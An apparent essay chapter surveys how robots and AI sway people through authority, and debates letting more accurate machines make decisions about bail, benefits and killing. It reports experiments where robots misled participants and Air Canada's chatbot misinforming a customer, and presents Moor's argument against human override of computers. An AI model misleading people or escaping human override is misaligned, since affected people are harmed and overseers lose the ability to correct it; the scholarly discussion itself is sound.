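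This dramatic result is weak evidence about the effect of human likeness. The robot did not converse and looked little like a person. It had a job title, lights and a pair of pointing arms, and the researchers guessed that it had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. The experiment did not compare the robot with a human guide or a lit arrow, so it cannot show how much of the result was due to its being a robot. The volunteers also knew that they were in a study, and may have assumed that the university would not let a robot lead them into danger.

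Results from simulated emergencies are very different. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021), a review by one of Robinette's co-authors, describes an online experiment in which a virtual robot offered to lead people to an exit. If the robot had made no earlier mistake and no crowd was running the other way, 75% followed it. That fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake, and to under 12% if people also saw a crowd running the other way. When several robots stood still and pointed people from one to the next, at most 27% followed their directions. People at home may be calmer and think more clearly, or they may have less reason to care. Wagner says his laboratory's physical experiments have had mixed success in confirming its simulations.

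Wagner nevertheless recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures and that people see them as such. This makes sense because people often fail to leave at all. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, some were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. But Wagner's first principle is that the robot must do no harm, and he wants developers to show that a robot meets this standard before anyone deploys it. Evidence that the robot is reliable has to come before it is given an authoritative manner, because that manner endangers people when the robot is wrong.

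### Obeying a robot in charge

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, had a robot give the orders in a milder version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a stranger. Participants had ten buttons to press, and the stranger was an actor who received no shocks. The robot gave the orders to 20 people, and a professor gave them to another 20. In each group, 90% pressed all ten buttons, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*.

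Robots may not have as much authority as professors. Groups of 20 are too small to rule out a sizeable difference, and a difference is hard to detect when nearly everyone obeys. The same psychologists found a gap when the task was dull instead of cruel. In a 2025 experiment by Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, which SWPS University describes, people had to change file extensions one after another while either a person or a humanoid robot called Pepper urged them on. Obedience was 63% under the robot and 75% under the person. People working for the robot were also slower, and processed an average of 224 files instead of 355.

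In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) found a much larger gap. Their 60 participants practised spotting military vehicles in blurry radar images. Whenever a participant asked to move on to the test, a human or robot coach urged them to keep practising, up to four times. After first asking to move on, participants continued for about 21 and a half minutes with the human coach and a little under ten minutes with the robot. Some talked back to the robot in strong language.

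The comparison between the two robots in that study matters more for Sharkey's argument. One was Nao, a small humanoid with a head and arms, and the other was a modified Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. Both had the same synthetic voice and script. People complied with Nao for 574 seconds and with the Roomba for 588, though Nao should have done better if looking like a person produced obedience. The researchers repeated the experiment with 91 air force cadets and added a large humanoid robot, in case Nao was too small and cute to command respect. They concluded from both studies that human likeness had only weak effects.

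In all these experiments, a human institution had put the robot in charge. The participants may have been obeying the university through the robot, much as a driver who stops at a red light is obeying the traffic authority. This makes the experiments weaker evidence about robots' own powers of persuasion, but no less relevant to schools and care homes, where the people in charge would also give a robot its position. A uniform or title may then influence people more than a face does, because it shows that somebody with authority has approved the machine.

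### Children and students

Adults can resist pressure from a group of robots. In Vollmer, Read and colleagues' *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), adults judged which of three lines matched a fourth. The task comes from Solomon Asch, who showed in the 1950s that people often go along with a group that is plainly wrong. One group of 20 adults heard three human accomplices answer first, another 20 heard three small humanoid robots, and a third 20 did the task alone. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices or robots all gave the same wrong answer. The human accomplices made adults less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect.

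The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, about half of them with the robots and the rest alone. When the robots were wrong, the children with them did worse than those who worked alone, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers. On the other rounds they did no worse, so the robots were not simply distracting them. The study did not test children with human peers, so it does not show whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do. The results are still a strong reason to treat children separately from adults, because robots that adults find easy to ignore may sway young children even about things they can see for themselves.

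A description can be enough to change how children judge a robot. In *The Minds That Matter*, experimenters showed children pictures of humanoid robots and told them what mental capacities each one had. The children rated robots described as having any kind of mind as better sources of information and better social partners than a robot described as having none.

Older students are not immune when a robot gives arguments. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, had 40 Swedish secondary-school students discuss eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot. It argued for the right answer six times and for the wrong one twice, on easy questions. To estimate how the students would have done unaided, the researchers used a diagnostic test that most of them had taken a month before. They gave each student an ability score θ and calculated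 the chance of a correct answer to each question as

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker students, and c allows for guessing. By this measure the robot moved 75% of the students beyond what their ability predicted, upwards when it was right and downwards when it was wrong.

A confident manner also made the robot more convincing. Students agreed with it 94.4% of the time when it spoke and looked certain, 82.6% when it was neutral and 71.4% when it hesitated. But the researchers varied its certainty only on questions where it was right, so they did not measure how much a confident manner helps a robot mislead people. They also did not compare the robot with a textbook or an on-screen chatbot giving the same arguments.

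Students with more experience of language models were more likely to go along with the robot, especially on the two questions where it was wrong. This is evidence against the hope that familiarity will solve the problem, as it may have done for politeness to desktop computers. People can stop treating a machine as a person and still become more willing to believe it because it has often been useful. That trust is partly reasonable, but it becomes a problem when someone relies on the machine for advice about a bullied child because it was good at homework.

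### Whether a body adds anything to fluent language

When Sharkey wrote, a machine that seemed socially competent was usually a robot. Many people now talk to language models, which have no body, and this raises the question of whether a body makes much difference.

Some older research suggests that a robot influences people more when it is physically present. Haring and colleagues cite a study in which people were more willing to carry out an unusual request from a robot in the room than from the same robot on video. Their own evidence was weaker. People practised for about 936 seconds with a coach beside them and 700 with one on a screen, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review, reports that a physically present tutor produced larger learning gains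 than a voice or an on-screen character. It also cites studies that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, or between a robot and a smart speaker. In one of these studies, trust in the robot grew over repeated sessions, a change that could not be detected in a single laboratory visit.

Recent work on systems built on language models is less conclusive. Abu-raddaha (2026), in *Botson*, built a low-cost humanoid robot run by a language model to study how a body affects trust, expecting gestures to help build the trust that voice assistants often fail to win. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) tested an animated human on a screen. Average trust was 7.05 out of 10 with the figure and 7.5 with only a voice, though these are simple averages with a wide spread. Users in a small exploratory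 study, *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), found a robot's gestures and voice particularly effective. But the robot also complimented them and avoided criticism whether or not they complied, which a chatbot can do just as well.

Fluent language may therefore produce much of the effect that people once attributed to robots' faces and bodies. If so, Sharkey's warning applies more widely, because adding a friendly conversational manner to benefits software costs an agency far less than buying a robot. A body still matters because it lets a machine occupy roles that a chatbot cannot, such as standing at a classroom door or looking after a toddler alone.

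### When a persuasive robot helps

In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, Formosa (2021) argues that the same presence and social skill could make people more autonomous. He rejects the idea that people must lose whatever independence robots gain. He thinks autonomous people need values of their own, an adequate range of options, and certain abilities, such as reflecting critically on their values and trusting themselves to do what they set out to do. Social robots could help people achieve more valuable ends, improve those abilities and make more authentic choices. Formosa thinks they could also do the opposite, make people's autonomy more vulnerable, or disrespect it. The outcome depends on how people design, regulate and use the robots.

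There is some evidence that socially competent robots can help people pursue their own goals. Haring and colleagues cite research in which robots helped people pursue weight loss over a long period. Similarly, a man who has decided to walk every day after a stroke might keep putting it off. A robot that gets him out of the house by being good company is persuading him to do what he already wanted to do. He would probably ignore a robot without social skills. Sorell and Draper likewise note that the designers of care robots may aim to help people live by their own choices.

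This is a good argument against banning human-like design altogether, but a much weaker one for putting robots in authority. The robot needs some charm to get the man out walking, but it does not need the power to report him as uncooperative or to decide whether he keeps his home help. Once it has such a power, he has a reason to please it, and his walks are weaker evidence of what he wants. Manipulation is still a risk even when the robot has no formal power. Sharkey and Sharkey repeat a warning from the roboticist Matthias Scheutz that a company could use people's attachment to a robot to sell them things.

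### Rules about the appearance itself

The most common legal response is to make developers or operators tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to give users such a notice and to repeat it at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to give a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours.

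California has laws on both sides of the dispute about intent. Its earlier law on bots, in force since 2019, applies only to someone who means to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Its law on companion chatbots depends on what a reasonable person would believe, so good intentions don't exempt an operator.

These duties correct the belief that the machine is a human being. This mistake is a real risk on the telephone or in a text chat, but hardly anyone makes it about a robot. The volunteers in the smoke-filled corridor knew they were following a robot. A notice that says "I am an AI" does not correct the belief that the AI understands the situation, and it may even increase the trust of someone who thinks computers are impartial and well informed. Sharkey and Sharkey also doubt that constant reminders would prevent attachment,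 and point out that such reminders might spoil the comfort a robot pet gives to an anxious patient.

It would be more useful for the machine to signal how far people should rely on it in each case. The Swedish students followed a hesitant robot less often, and González-Oliveras and colleagues recommend that educational robots appear only as certain as their statements are reliable. But the hesitant robot in their experiment was right, so its hesitation put some students off correct answers. A robot would be much less useful if it always sounded unsure. To sound unsure at the right moments, it has to detect when it is likely to be wrong, and it may not notice when it has misread a scene.

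Other rules could deal with the cues that people add. A school can refuse to give a robot a badge or a title, and some laws already keep AI from using professional titles. Sharkey and Sharkey want limits on advertising that exaggerates what a robot can do. This seems sensible given how much a description alone influenced children. They would also forbid robots that pose as friends from using people's data to manipulate them.

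Their most demanding proposal is to reverse the burden of proof, as with new medicines. Robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people would be prohibited until the manufacturer produced convincing evidence that they benefit people's wellbeing. This would be heavy-handed if applied to every talking toy, and it could keep a useful robot seal out of a care home for years. It is easier to justify for a robot put in charge of people, because the children most easily swayed by it are also the least able to complain.

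## Whether a more accurate machine should decide

A friendly voice or an official-looking badge is a bad reason to let a machine decide about people. A much better reason is that the machine makes fewer mistakes. The argument goes like this:

1. An organisation that decides about people owes them the most accurate decision available.
2. For some kinds of decision, a machine is more accurate than the people who now decide.
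3. So the machine should make those decisions.

This is probably the strongest argument against limits like Sharkey's, because it appeals to the interests of the people she wanted to protect. For example, a woman who loses her housing benefit because an official made a mistake gains little from knowing that the official was human.

### Moor's case for letting computers decide

Moor made a version of this argument in 1979. He imagined a computer whose diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than human decisions did. He thought there would then be "a powerful moral argument for letting computers decide", even though people might still want to make those decisions themselves.

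Moor rejected two other rules that sound sensible. One was that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. He replied that some loss of competence may be worth accepting to spare people dangerous or very boring work, such as a long space flight. The other was that people should always be able to override a computer. He imagined that computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than people do, and that the accident rate soared whenever people took over. In that case, he thought, it would be better not to let them take over.

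The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had objected that computers are outsiders to human affairs, so they would always decide on grounds that people should not accept. Moor answered that outsiders may lack information but can be competent once they have it. For example, a computer never gets a bacterial infection but may be very good at deciding how to treat one.

Moor therefore wanted people to use computers wherever doing so served human goals better, except for decisions about basic goals and values. He thought anyone proposing to use a computer should explain what it is competent at, how they know, and why it is a better choice than a person in that situation.

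In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025) disputes the idea that people can reserve the choice of values for themselves. She argues that values are intertwined with computer decision-making.

Bail software shows why this is plausible. If a program gives a defendant a 35% chance of reoffending, somebody has to decide whether that counts as high risk. Statistics cannot settle this, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal justice. A lower threshold flags more people who would not reoffend, and a higher one misses more people who will. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a similar choice at an earlier stage, when designers represent need as a predicted cost or merit as a score. An agency that measures need by past medical bills will overlook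 someone who could never get an appointment.

Moor could reply that people still choose the threshold and the measure of need. That reply is good if somebody knows they are making the choice and has the authority to make it. It is weaker if the choice is left to a vendor's default, or if a model trained on old decisions copies the officials' priorities. Johnson's objection makes Moor's one limit much wider than he thought, because using software to sort defendants into high and low risk always involves a choice between values. It doesn't show that computers should stay out of such decisions.

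### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Researchers often compare people with machines on bail decisions because later events provide a partial check: a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison. It trained an algorithm on records from New York and simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

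Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed some of them because of something not in the records, such as a gang tattoo. An algorithm trained only on released defendants could then mistake dangerous people for safe ones with the same recorded details.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this problem partly by relying on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record. The algorithm picked the riskiest of them to jail, until the share jailed matched that of the strict judges. The researchers could then compare crime rates without guessing how any jailed person would have behaved. The method is clever, but it needs judges who differ in leniency and cases that are assigned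 more or less at random.

Lenders and employers have the same problem. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. It could find out by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants its software would refuse, but most organisations would rather not risk losing money on such a test. Without a check like this, a high accuracy figure may describe only the people the organisation accepted.

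The tools that courts actually use are less impressive than the New York simulation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most of them rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Researchers often measure them by the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a random person who reoffends than to a random person who does not. A coin would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Six American pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. (Plain accuracy can be misleading here. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that clears everybody is right more than 95% of the time.)

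Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between algorithms and people have had mixed results. The legal scholar Aziz Huq is more confident. He argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that machine learning will often make fewer errors than most people at tasks both can do. One study he cites estimated that replacing judges' decisions with machine-led ones could cut repeat offending among people released after domestic-violence charges from 20% to 10%. The second premise therefore seems true of some predictions, but a court cannot assume that it is true of the tool it has bought.

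### Judges against a language model

Researchers have used language models to extend the comparison between people and machines from predicting behaviour to applying the law. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 American federal judges. A woman was severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and her damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

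Half the versions of the case used Wyoming's rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others used South Dakota's more flexible standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived. They also varied which person was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

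The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic person.

This result is striking, but the experimenters decided which answers counted as correct. A judge who reached a different answer under South Dakota's standard may have been using the discretion it allows. That explanation is much less convincing for Wyoming's rule, which leaves little to interpret. Posner and Saran also mention legal realism, which holds that judges depart from formal law for moral and practical reasons. If those departures help the law develop and keep public support, a machine that never departs from the rules could do harm.

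Realism doesn't justify everything human judges do, however. In *Judge AI* (2026), their earlier study of a war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran found that GPT agreed with human judges most of the time but followed precedent more closely. The human judges had upheld a sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent favoured reversing it than when precedent favoured upholding it, a pattern that is hard to justify under any theory of good judging.

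Posner and Saran cite a 2025 experiment in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the legal questions when researchers repeated them word for word. In Posner and Saran's own study, the newest reasoning models had the strongest results, so this weakness may be temporary. A more lasting concern is that GPT-5 received a file in which another judge had already established the facts, whereas a trial judge may have to work out which witness is lying before applying the law.

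### 1,200 mistakes or 800

Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a year. Its officials get 12% of them wrong and new software would get 8% wrong, so the software would reduce the number of mistakes from 1,200 to 800. That is a large gain, and anyone who wants to keep the officials should admit that 400 more people a year would get a wrong decision.

But the totals don't show what kind of mistakes these are. The officials might wrongly refuse 300 people and wrongly pay 900, while the software wrongly refuses 600 and wrongly pays 200. The software is more accurate, but it denies twice as many people money they should have had. If a wrongful refusal is *w* times as bad as a wrongful payment, the officials do 300*w* + 900 units of harm and the software does 600*w* + 200. The officials do less harm if *w* is greater than about 2.3. Someone has to choose *w*, and Johnson thinks this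 kind of value judgement cannot be kept separate from the decisions.

It also matters who suffers the mistakes. Fifty officials with 200 cases each would make about 24 mistakes apiece, probably not all of the same kind. One might be careless about rent and another too hard on students. The software treats every case the same way. Suppose it misreads irregular wages, and all 800 of its mistakes fall on the 1,000 claimants who have them. Then 80% of those claimants get a wrong decision, compared with 12% if officials had handled their claims and the officials' mistakes were spread evenly across all claimants.

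The first premise is therefore ambiguous. The software makes the most accurate decisions available for the 10,000 claimants as a group, but not for a cleaner whose shifts change every week. If the agency knows about the problem, it can send the 1,000 difficult claims to officials and leave the rest to the software, which would reduce the total to 120 mistakes. If it doesn't know, the software's high average accuracy may be why nobody looks for the problem. Narayanan (2025), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, warns more generally that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

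Repeated errors also make second chances less useful. Suppose all the mistakes are wrongful refusals and everyone affected applies again. If a different official handled each new application and made mistakes independently of the first, 144 of the 1,200 people wrongly refused by officials would be refused again. Real officials share training and prejudices, so the number would be higher. The same software, given the same facts, would refuse all 800 of its applicants again. When many employers buy the same hiring software, a candidate it wrongly rejects may not get an interview from any of them.

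On the other hand, an agency that discovers the wage problem can correct the software once and reopen all 800 cases. Retraining 50 officials would be slower and less reliable. Huq gives this as a reason to improve machines rather than replace them with people. He is right about the repair, but it can happen only after somebody notices the fault.

### Being judged as an individual

Even without these faults, a machine might be the wrong decision-maker if we owe people something other than accuracy. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. We can test whether objections based on these considerations are really about error by imagining a machine that never makes a mistake and seeing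 which objections remain.

Some people want an organisation to judge each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this kind of individual justice. A model trained on past cases can't provide it in this strict sense, because it works by generalising from those cases.

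Huq replies that people generalise too, and that nothing prevents a machine from using evidence about the individual. He accepts a narrower version of the objection, which he explains with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue forms a belief that depends on what is on the screen, while the owner, who is out and bets on blue, would believe the same thing whatever was on it. Huq thinks this difference matters when a decision assigns blame for something in the past. If courts convicted people because of statistics about their group, staying innocent would not protect them, so the threat of punishment would not deter them.

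He thinks it doesn't matter for predictions such as those used in bail decisions, since governments already rely on statistics when they require seat belts or vaccinations. The comparison is not very convincing, because a seat-belt law places a small burden on everybody, while a refusal of bail places a heavy one on a single person based on what others like him have done.

A flawless machine would remove much of this objection but not all of it. If it decided a claim for housing benefit, it would take account of everything relevant about the claimant, and it is hard to see what further individual treatment she could want. The objection still applies to punishment. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe a right to be treated as an individual, however fair and accurate they are. Even if a man will certainly steal again, giving him a longer sentence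 for that reason punishes him for a theft he has not committed. The same would be true if a human judge made the prediction, so this is an argument against basing punishment on predictions, whoever makes them, and does not specifically rule out machines in court.

### Reasons, and someone who can answer

An automated background check mistakenly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was turned away when she sought federal housing assistance. She got the error corrected only when "one conscientious human being," as the data scientist Cathy O'Neil put it, looked into it. Her case suggests that people should get the reasons for a decision from someone who might change their mind after hearing a reply. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, adds that even an applicant who gets an explanation they can understand cannot challenge the computer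 itself.

Huq has several answers. Governments make many decisions without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. The people who design a system also have reasons for how it decides, but they supply them in advance. And where the law lists exactly which facts count, an applicant's other facts are irrelevant. The last answer doesn't help Taylor, whose problem was a false record about a fact that did count.

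His most troublesome answer is that appeals also let in people who deserved to lose. He calls them "Elizabeth Taylors", and expects money and education to influence who appeals. The benefits example shows when he is right. Suppose that all 800 of the software's mistakes are wrongful refusals, and that everyone it refuses appeals to officials who are wrong 12% of the time. The officials correct 704 of the mistakes. If the software has also rightly refused 2,000 people, they wrongly pay 240 of these, leaving 336 mistakes in all. If it has rightly refused 6,000 people, they wrongly pay 720, leaving 816, which is slightly worse than having no appeals. So Huq's objection is serious where most applicants fail, and much weaker where most succeed. (Officials who have seen the software's answer may do better or worse than 12%.)

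Language models complicate the demand for a listener, because they can respond to an objection and change their recommendation. Nevada planned to use such a system to draft rulings on contested unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and evidence. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee reviewing and signing each ruling. The claimant might get clearer reasons than before, but a referee who has spent five minutes on them may be unable to explain why they are right if the claimant disagrees.

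If the machine never made a mistake, nothing a claimant said could show that it had applied the law wrongly. Huq suspects that the remaining wish to deal with a person may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may in time prefer decisions by AI. A hearing that could never change anything would be rather hollow, and perhaps insulting. But a claimant may accept that the rule was applied correctly and still argue that the rule is cruel. However accurate the machine is, she then needs to reach someone with the authority to make an exception or get the rule changed.

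### Dignity in decisions to kill

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council on weapons that could select and attack targets without further human involvement. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if the weapons obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. He thought a person should deliberate about a killing. Someone whom a machine selects and kills is treated only as a target and has no human being to appeal to.

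The objection is to killing people in this way, so it doesn't cover every decision on which a life depends. Moor's medical computer also makes life-and-death decisions, but it is hard to see how using it disrespects a patient whose life it saves.

Huq distrusts appeals to dignity because the word means so many things. He cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices alone using it in five ways. He also points out that human decisions can be humiliating. A welfare claimant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who takes a dislike to her, and some users of a therapy chatbot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. These examples are good reason to doubt that a benefits office always shows more respect than software does. They have little bearing on Heyns's case, which concerns killing, a far greater harm than embarrassment.

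A human decision doesn't guarantee respect in war either. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked aircraft in certain circumstances. Humans would have made that decision, but the court held that it would treat people as objects. By Heyns's argument, therefore, it isn't enough for a person to press the button, since a soldier who fires at coordinates on a screen may never think about who is there.

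Heyns's objection would still hold against a weapon that never hit the wrong person, but it is harder to say whether it should prevail. If such a weapon spared hundreds of civilians whom soldiers would have killed by mistake, a ban would sacrifice those civilians so that a human being could deliberate before killing the enemy. The civilians have dignity too, and his argument alone doesn't show that theirs matters less.

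### Decisions the public cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher is concerned with the public as a whole rather than with each affected person. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do within it. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand how they are made, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both, even when the results are good. He models this on David Estlund's argument about rule by experts, who might know best and still be unable to justify their decisions in terms that other people can understand.

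Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Software puts each new item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products end up side by side. This reduces waste and speeds up the work, but the workers can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that tax collection or law-making could become dependent on software in the same way. He thinks citizens should be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to look for likely tax evaders, not just know that it does so, though they needn't be able to examine every line of code. Trade secrets, self-taught models and layers of interacting software all make that difficult.

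He accepts that algorithms can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and that careful design might reduce bias. The loss of understanding has to be weighed against these benefits, and he doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights. It also questions whether standards meant for human rulers apply to algorithms. Huq doubts that a legitimate state must involve each person in its deliberations, and he notes that an ordinary defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as any algorithm. That is a fair criticism of courts, but a defendant can hire a lawyer who understands the court, while in Danaher's worst case even the programmers don't understand the system.

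Danaher's argument holds up better than most even if the machine is flawless. Citizens would need a way to check that it was flawless, or they would have only the government's word for it. And a machine can be perfectly accurate only in relation to some rule or goal, which may be a bad one. Judges and officials who hesitate to apply a harsh law sometimes show legislators what is wrong with it, whereas a perfect machine would apply it to everyone. Huq accepts that human discretion can help law develop, but observes that other institutions can do this too, and that it doesn't give each person a right to a human decision. This seems correct, since an agency could meet the need by having officials decide some cases and study the rest, even if most claimants never dealt with an official.

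Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also satisfy due process, privacy and equality requirements. He would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component, because he thought machine learning was good only at prediction. GPT-5's performance on the accident case shows that this view of machine learning is out of date. But applying a legal standard is still very different from deciding what the standard should be.

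Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the existing European right has failed to make decisions accurate or protect dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency in other ways. A right to better machines would at least give Catherine Taylor grounds to complain about the faulty records, and might help the next person they would have harmed. But the benefits agency would still have to choose between 300 wrongful refusals and 600 before anyone could calibrate the software, and claimants would need to know who made that choice to dispute it.

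## Who answers for an automated decision

A claimant who wants to dispute a refusal needs to find someone who has to explain it. If she asks who is responsible, she may get several true answers. The software is responsible in that it produced the refusal. The head of the agency is responsible for everything the agency does. A programmer who left three years ago may be responsible for the faulty income rule.

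### What "responsible" can mean

The philosopher Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), distinguished six senses of the word and considered in which of them a computer could be responsible for deciding something. Five senses matter most for automated decisions:

- Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. A storm can be causally responsible for a flood, and software for a refusal.
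- Role responsibility means having the job of seeing to something, as a lifeguard does at a pool.
- Moral responsibility means that others can fairly blame or praise someone for what happened. Philosophers usually require that the person had some control over it and knew, or could have known, what they were doing.
- Legal responsibility means that the law can make someone pay compensation or punish them.
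- Answerability means being the one who must explain and justify a decision and accept the consequences if it was wrong.

A machine can be causally responsible for an outcome. It can also have a role, but only in the sense that a pump has the job of keeping a cellar dry, since neither has a duty it could neglect. Moral responsibility requires a moral agent, and nothing so far shows that any machine is one.

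Legislators partly decide who or what can be held legally responsible, and they have long included companies, even though companies are not people. But a machine that owned nothing could compensate a victim only with money that a person or company had set aside. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia considered the case of a customer whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay.

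A language model can help explain a decision, but it can't accept the consequences. It has no job to lose or money to give back, and it usually can't promise that the agency will treat the next claimant differently.

People can be answerable for a mistake without being to blame for it. For example, a minister who took office last week has to answer for a mistake her predecessor made, but she isn't to blame for it. This distinction matters because the best-known philosophical argument about responsibility for machines is about blame.

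Kuflik also thought it reasonable to defer to greater expertise, "whether human or cybernetic", but said that people who do so keep a "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be prepared to check, at least periodically, whether the expert is doing what they authorised it to do, and to take the authority back if necessary. A more reliable machine may need fewer checks, but someone still has to check whether it remains reliable.

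### The argument that nobody is to blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, who also criticised Arkin's military software, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over a machine that goes on learning from experience after its developer has released it.
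3. The machine itself can't be to blame.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, nobody is to blame.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system is supposed to make its own choices. The officer who sent it out didn't choose its targets. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the people it kills, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

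This argument gets stronger as machines become more capable, unlike the argument from poor moral judgement. A weapon that can choose its own targets leaves the officer less to decide.

The most natural reply is that using the machine was itself a choice. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a park can be to blame for a bite without knowing in advance whom the dog will bite. Similarly, the benefits agency whose software would make 800 mistakes a year can foresee them, even though it can't say whose claims they will affect. The second premise therefore requires too much foresight, because people can be to blame for a kind of harm without being able to predict the particular case.

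Under this reply, there isn't always somebody to blame. The agency's officials would have made 1,200 mistakes, so choosing the software may have been reasonable, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for one particular refusal. The agency can still explain the refusal, correct it and pay what it owes, just as a hospital has to explain a patient's death from a known complication even when the surgeon did everything properly.

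### Finding the people behind the machine

Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that a computer system is a moral entity but not a moral agent. What it does depends on the intentions of its designer and its user, and on what the designer built into it. Blaming the system alone therefore leaves out the designer's and the user's intentions. This seems right, and it helps an investigator decide whose conduct to examine. It is less helpful for dividing the blame, particularly when 200 people at four companies designed the system.

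In *Attributing agency to automated systems* (2018), the philosopher Sven Nyholm granted that a self-driving car is an agent of a limited kind, but thought that it acts in collaboration with people, under their supervision and authority. These people set its goals, watch how it performs, and can stop it or change its software. He thought that someone is usually responsible, and that the difficulty is deciding which of these people it is.

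Nyholm's account fits a car company that monitors its own fleet, but it fits less well when the supervisory powers are split between organisations. For example, a benefits agency may see complaints about a model that only the developer can change, while the developer never sees them. Each can truthfully say that it lacked something it needed to prevent the harm.

John Danaher, by contrast, thinks that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His example in *Tragic choices and the virtue of techno-responsibility gaps* (2022) is a choice in which every option wrongs somebody. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whichever patient she chooses, she may feel guilty for years, and the other patient's family may blame her. Letting a machine choose might spare her some of the guilt and blame. Danaher accepts that delegation has drawbacks, and he doesn't recommend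 it for every hard choice.

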